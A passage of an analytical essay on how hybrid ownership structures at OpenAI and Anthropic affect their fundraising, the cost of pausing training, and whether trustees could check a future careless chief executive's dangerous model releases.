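Hybrid developers have raised as much money as any rival. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its November share offering. Anthropic's shares opened about a third above the offering price, according to the Hindustan Times. Investors wanted more stock than they could get, even though they knew about the trust and knew they could never outvote the founders. Google and Meta have less need to persuade outside investors because they can pay for much of their AI work with profits from their other businesses.

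Their models are also among the most capable. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, and overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra three points behind Claude Fable 5.2 on that index and level with it on another. These indexes don't account for what a model cost to build, so they are only indirect evidence of efficiency.

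On this evidence, the present ownership forms have not slowed OpenAI or Anthropic or left either short of money. But the forms are weaker than they were. OpenAI's profit cap, the strictest limit on profit, made it harder to raise money, and investors made the company agree to remove it. Anthropic has never had a cap. The comparison also suffers from survivorship bias, because a hybrid that could not raise capital would no longer be a leading developer and so would be left out.

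A pause now costs more than it did when these companies were small. Anthropic has computing contracts that it must pay for whether or not it uses the capacity. If the entire $69.8 billion due within a year were for computing, and all of that computing sat idle during a two-week pause, Anthropic would waste about $2.7 billion. The true figure would be much lower, since Anthropic would keep serving customers during a pause in training. Losing customers is a separate risk, since many have no long-term contract and the five largest provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

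### After the founders

On the day of the listing, Amodei said Anthropic would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and would not bend to business or political pressure. This promise is stronger than the policy Anthropic has had since February, but it depends on him, and nobody can sue to enforce it. If Goldblatt is right that conviction decided the Pentagon dispute, there is reason to trust the promise while Amodei is in charge, but also to worry about what happens after he leaves.

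A hybrid's structure could matter much more under a careless successor than it does now. Suppose a careful chief executive would make a dangerous release in 5% of hard cases and a careless successor in 50%, and that a guardian stops 40% of those releases. The guardian would lower the rate from 5% to 3% under the careful executive and from 50% to 30% under the successor, preventing ten times as many dangerous releases. A hybrid's early years would then be a poor guide to how much its guardian matters, because its founders would attempt few dangerous releases for the guardian to stop.

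The argument assumes that an oversight body will be as good at stopping releases later as it would be now, but it may be worse. Anthropic's trustees consult the chief executive when they choose their successors, and in 2026 they were slow to fill the board seat that would have restored their majority. A trust that has never opposed popular, well-meaning founders has no practice in opposing anyone. It might first try to oppose an executive who has the support of staff and suppliers, as Altman did at OpenAI in 2023.

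The outcome could also be better than that, because a careless successor would give trustees a clearer reason to act than a founder they trust. Anthropic's founders would also eventually lose the votes to choose the rest of the board. The Los Angeles Times puts that about three years after fewer than three of them remain at the company, while other accounts put it at 90 days. The attorneys general of Delaware and California will keep their powers over OpenAI whoever runs it. The outcome is less certain while the founders remain. The Los Angeles Times considers it unclear how Anthropic would resolve a conflict if the trustees decided that the founders themselves had lost their commitment to safety.
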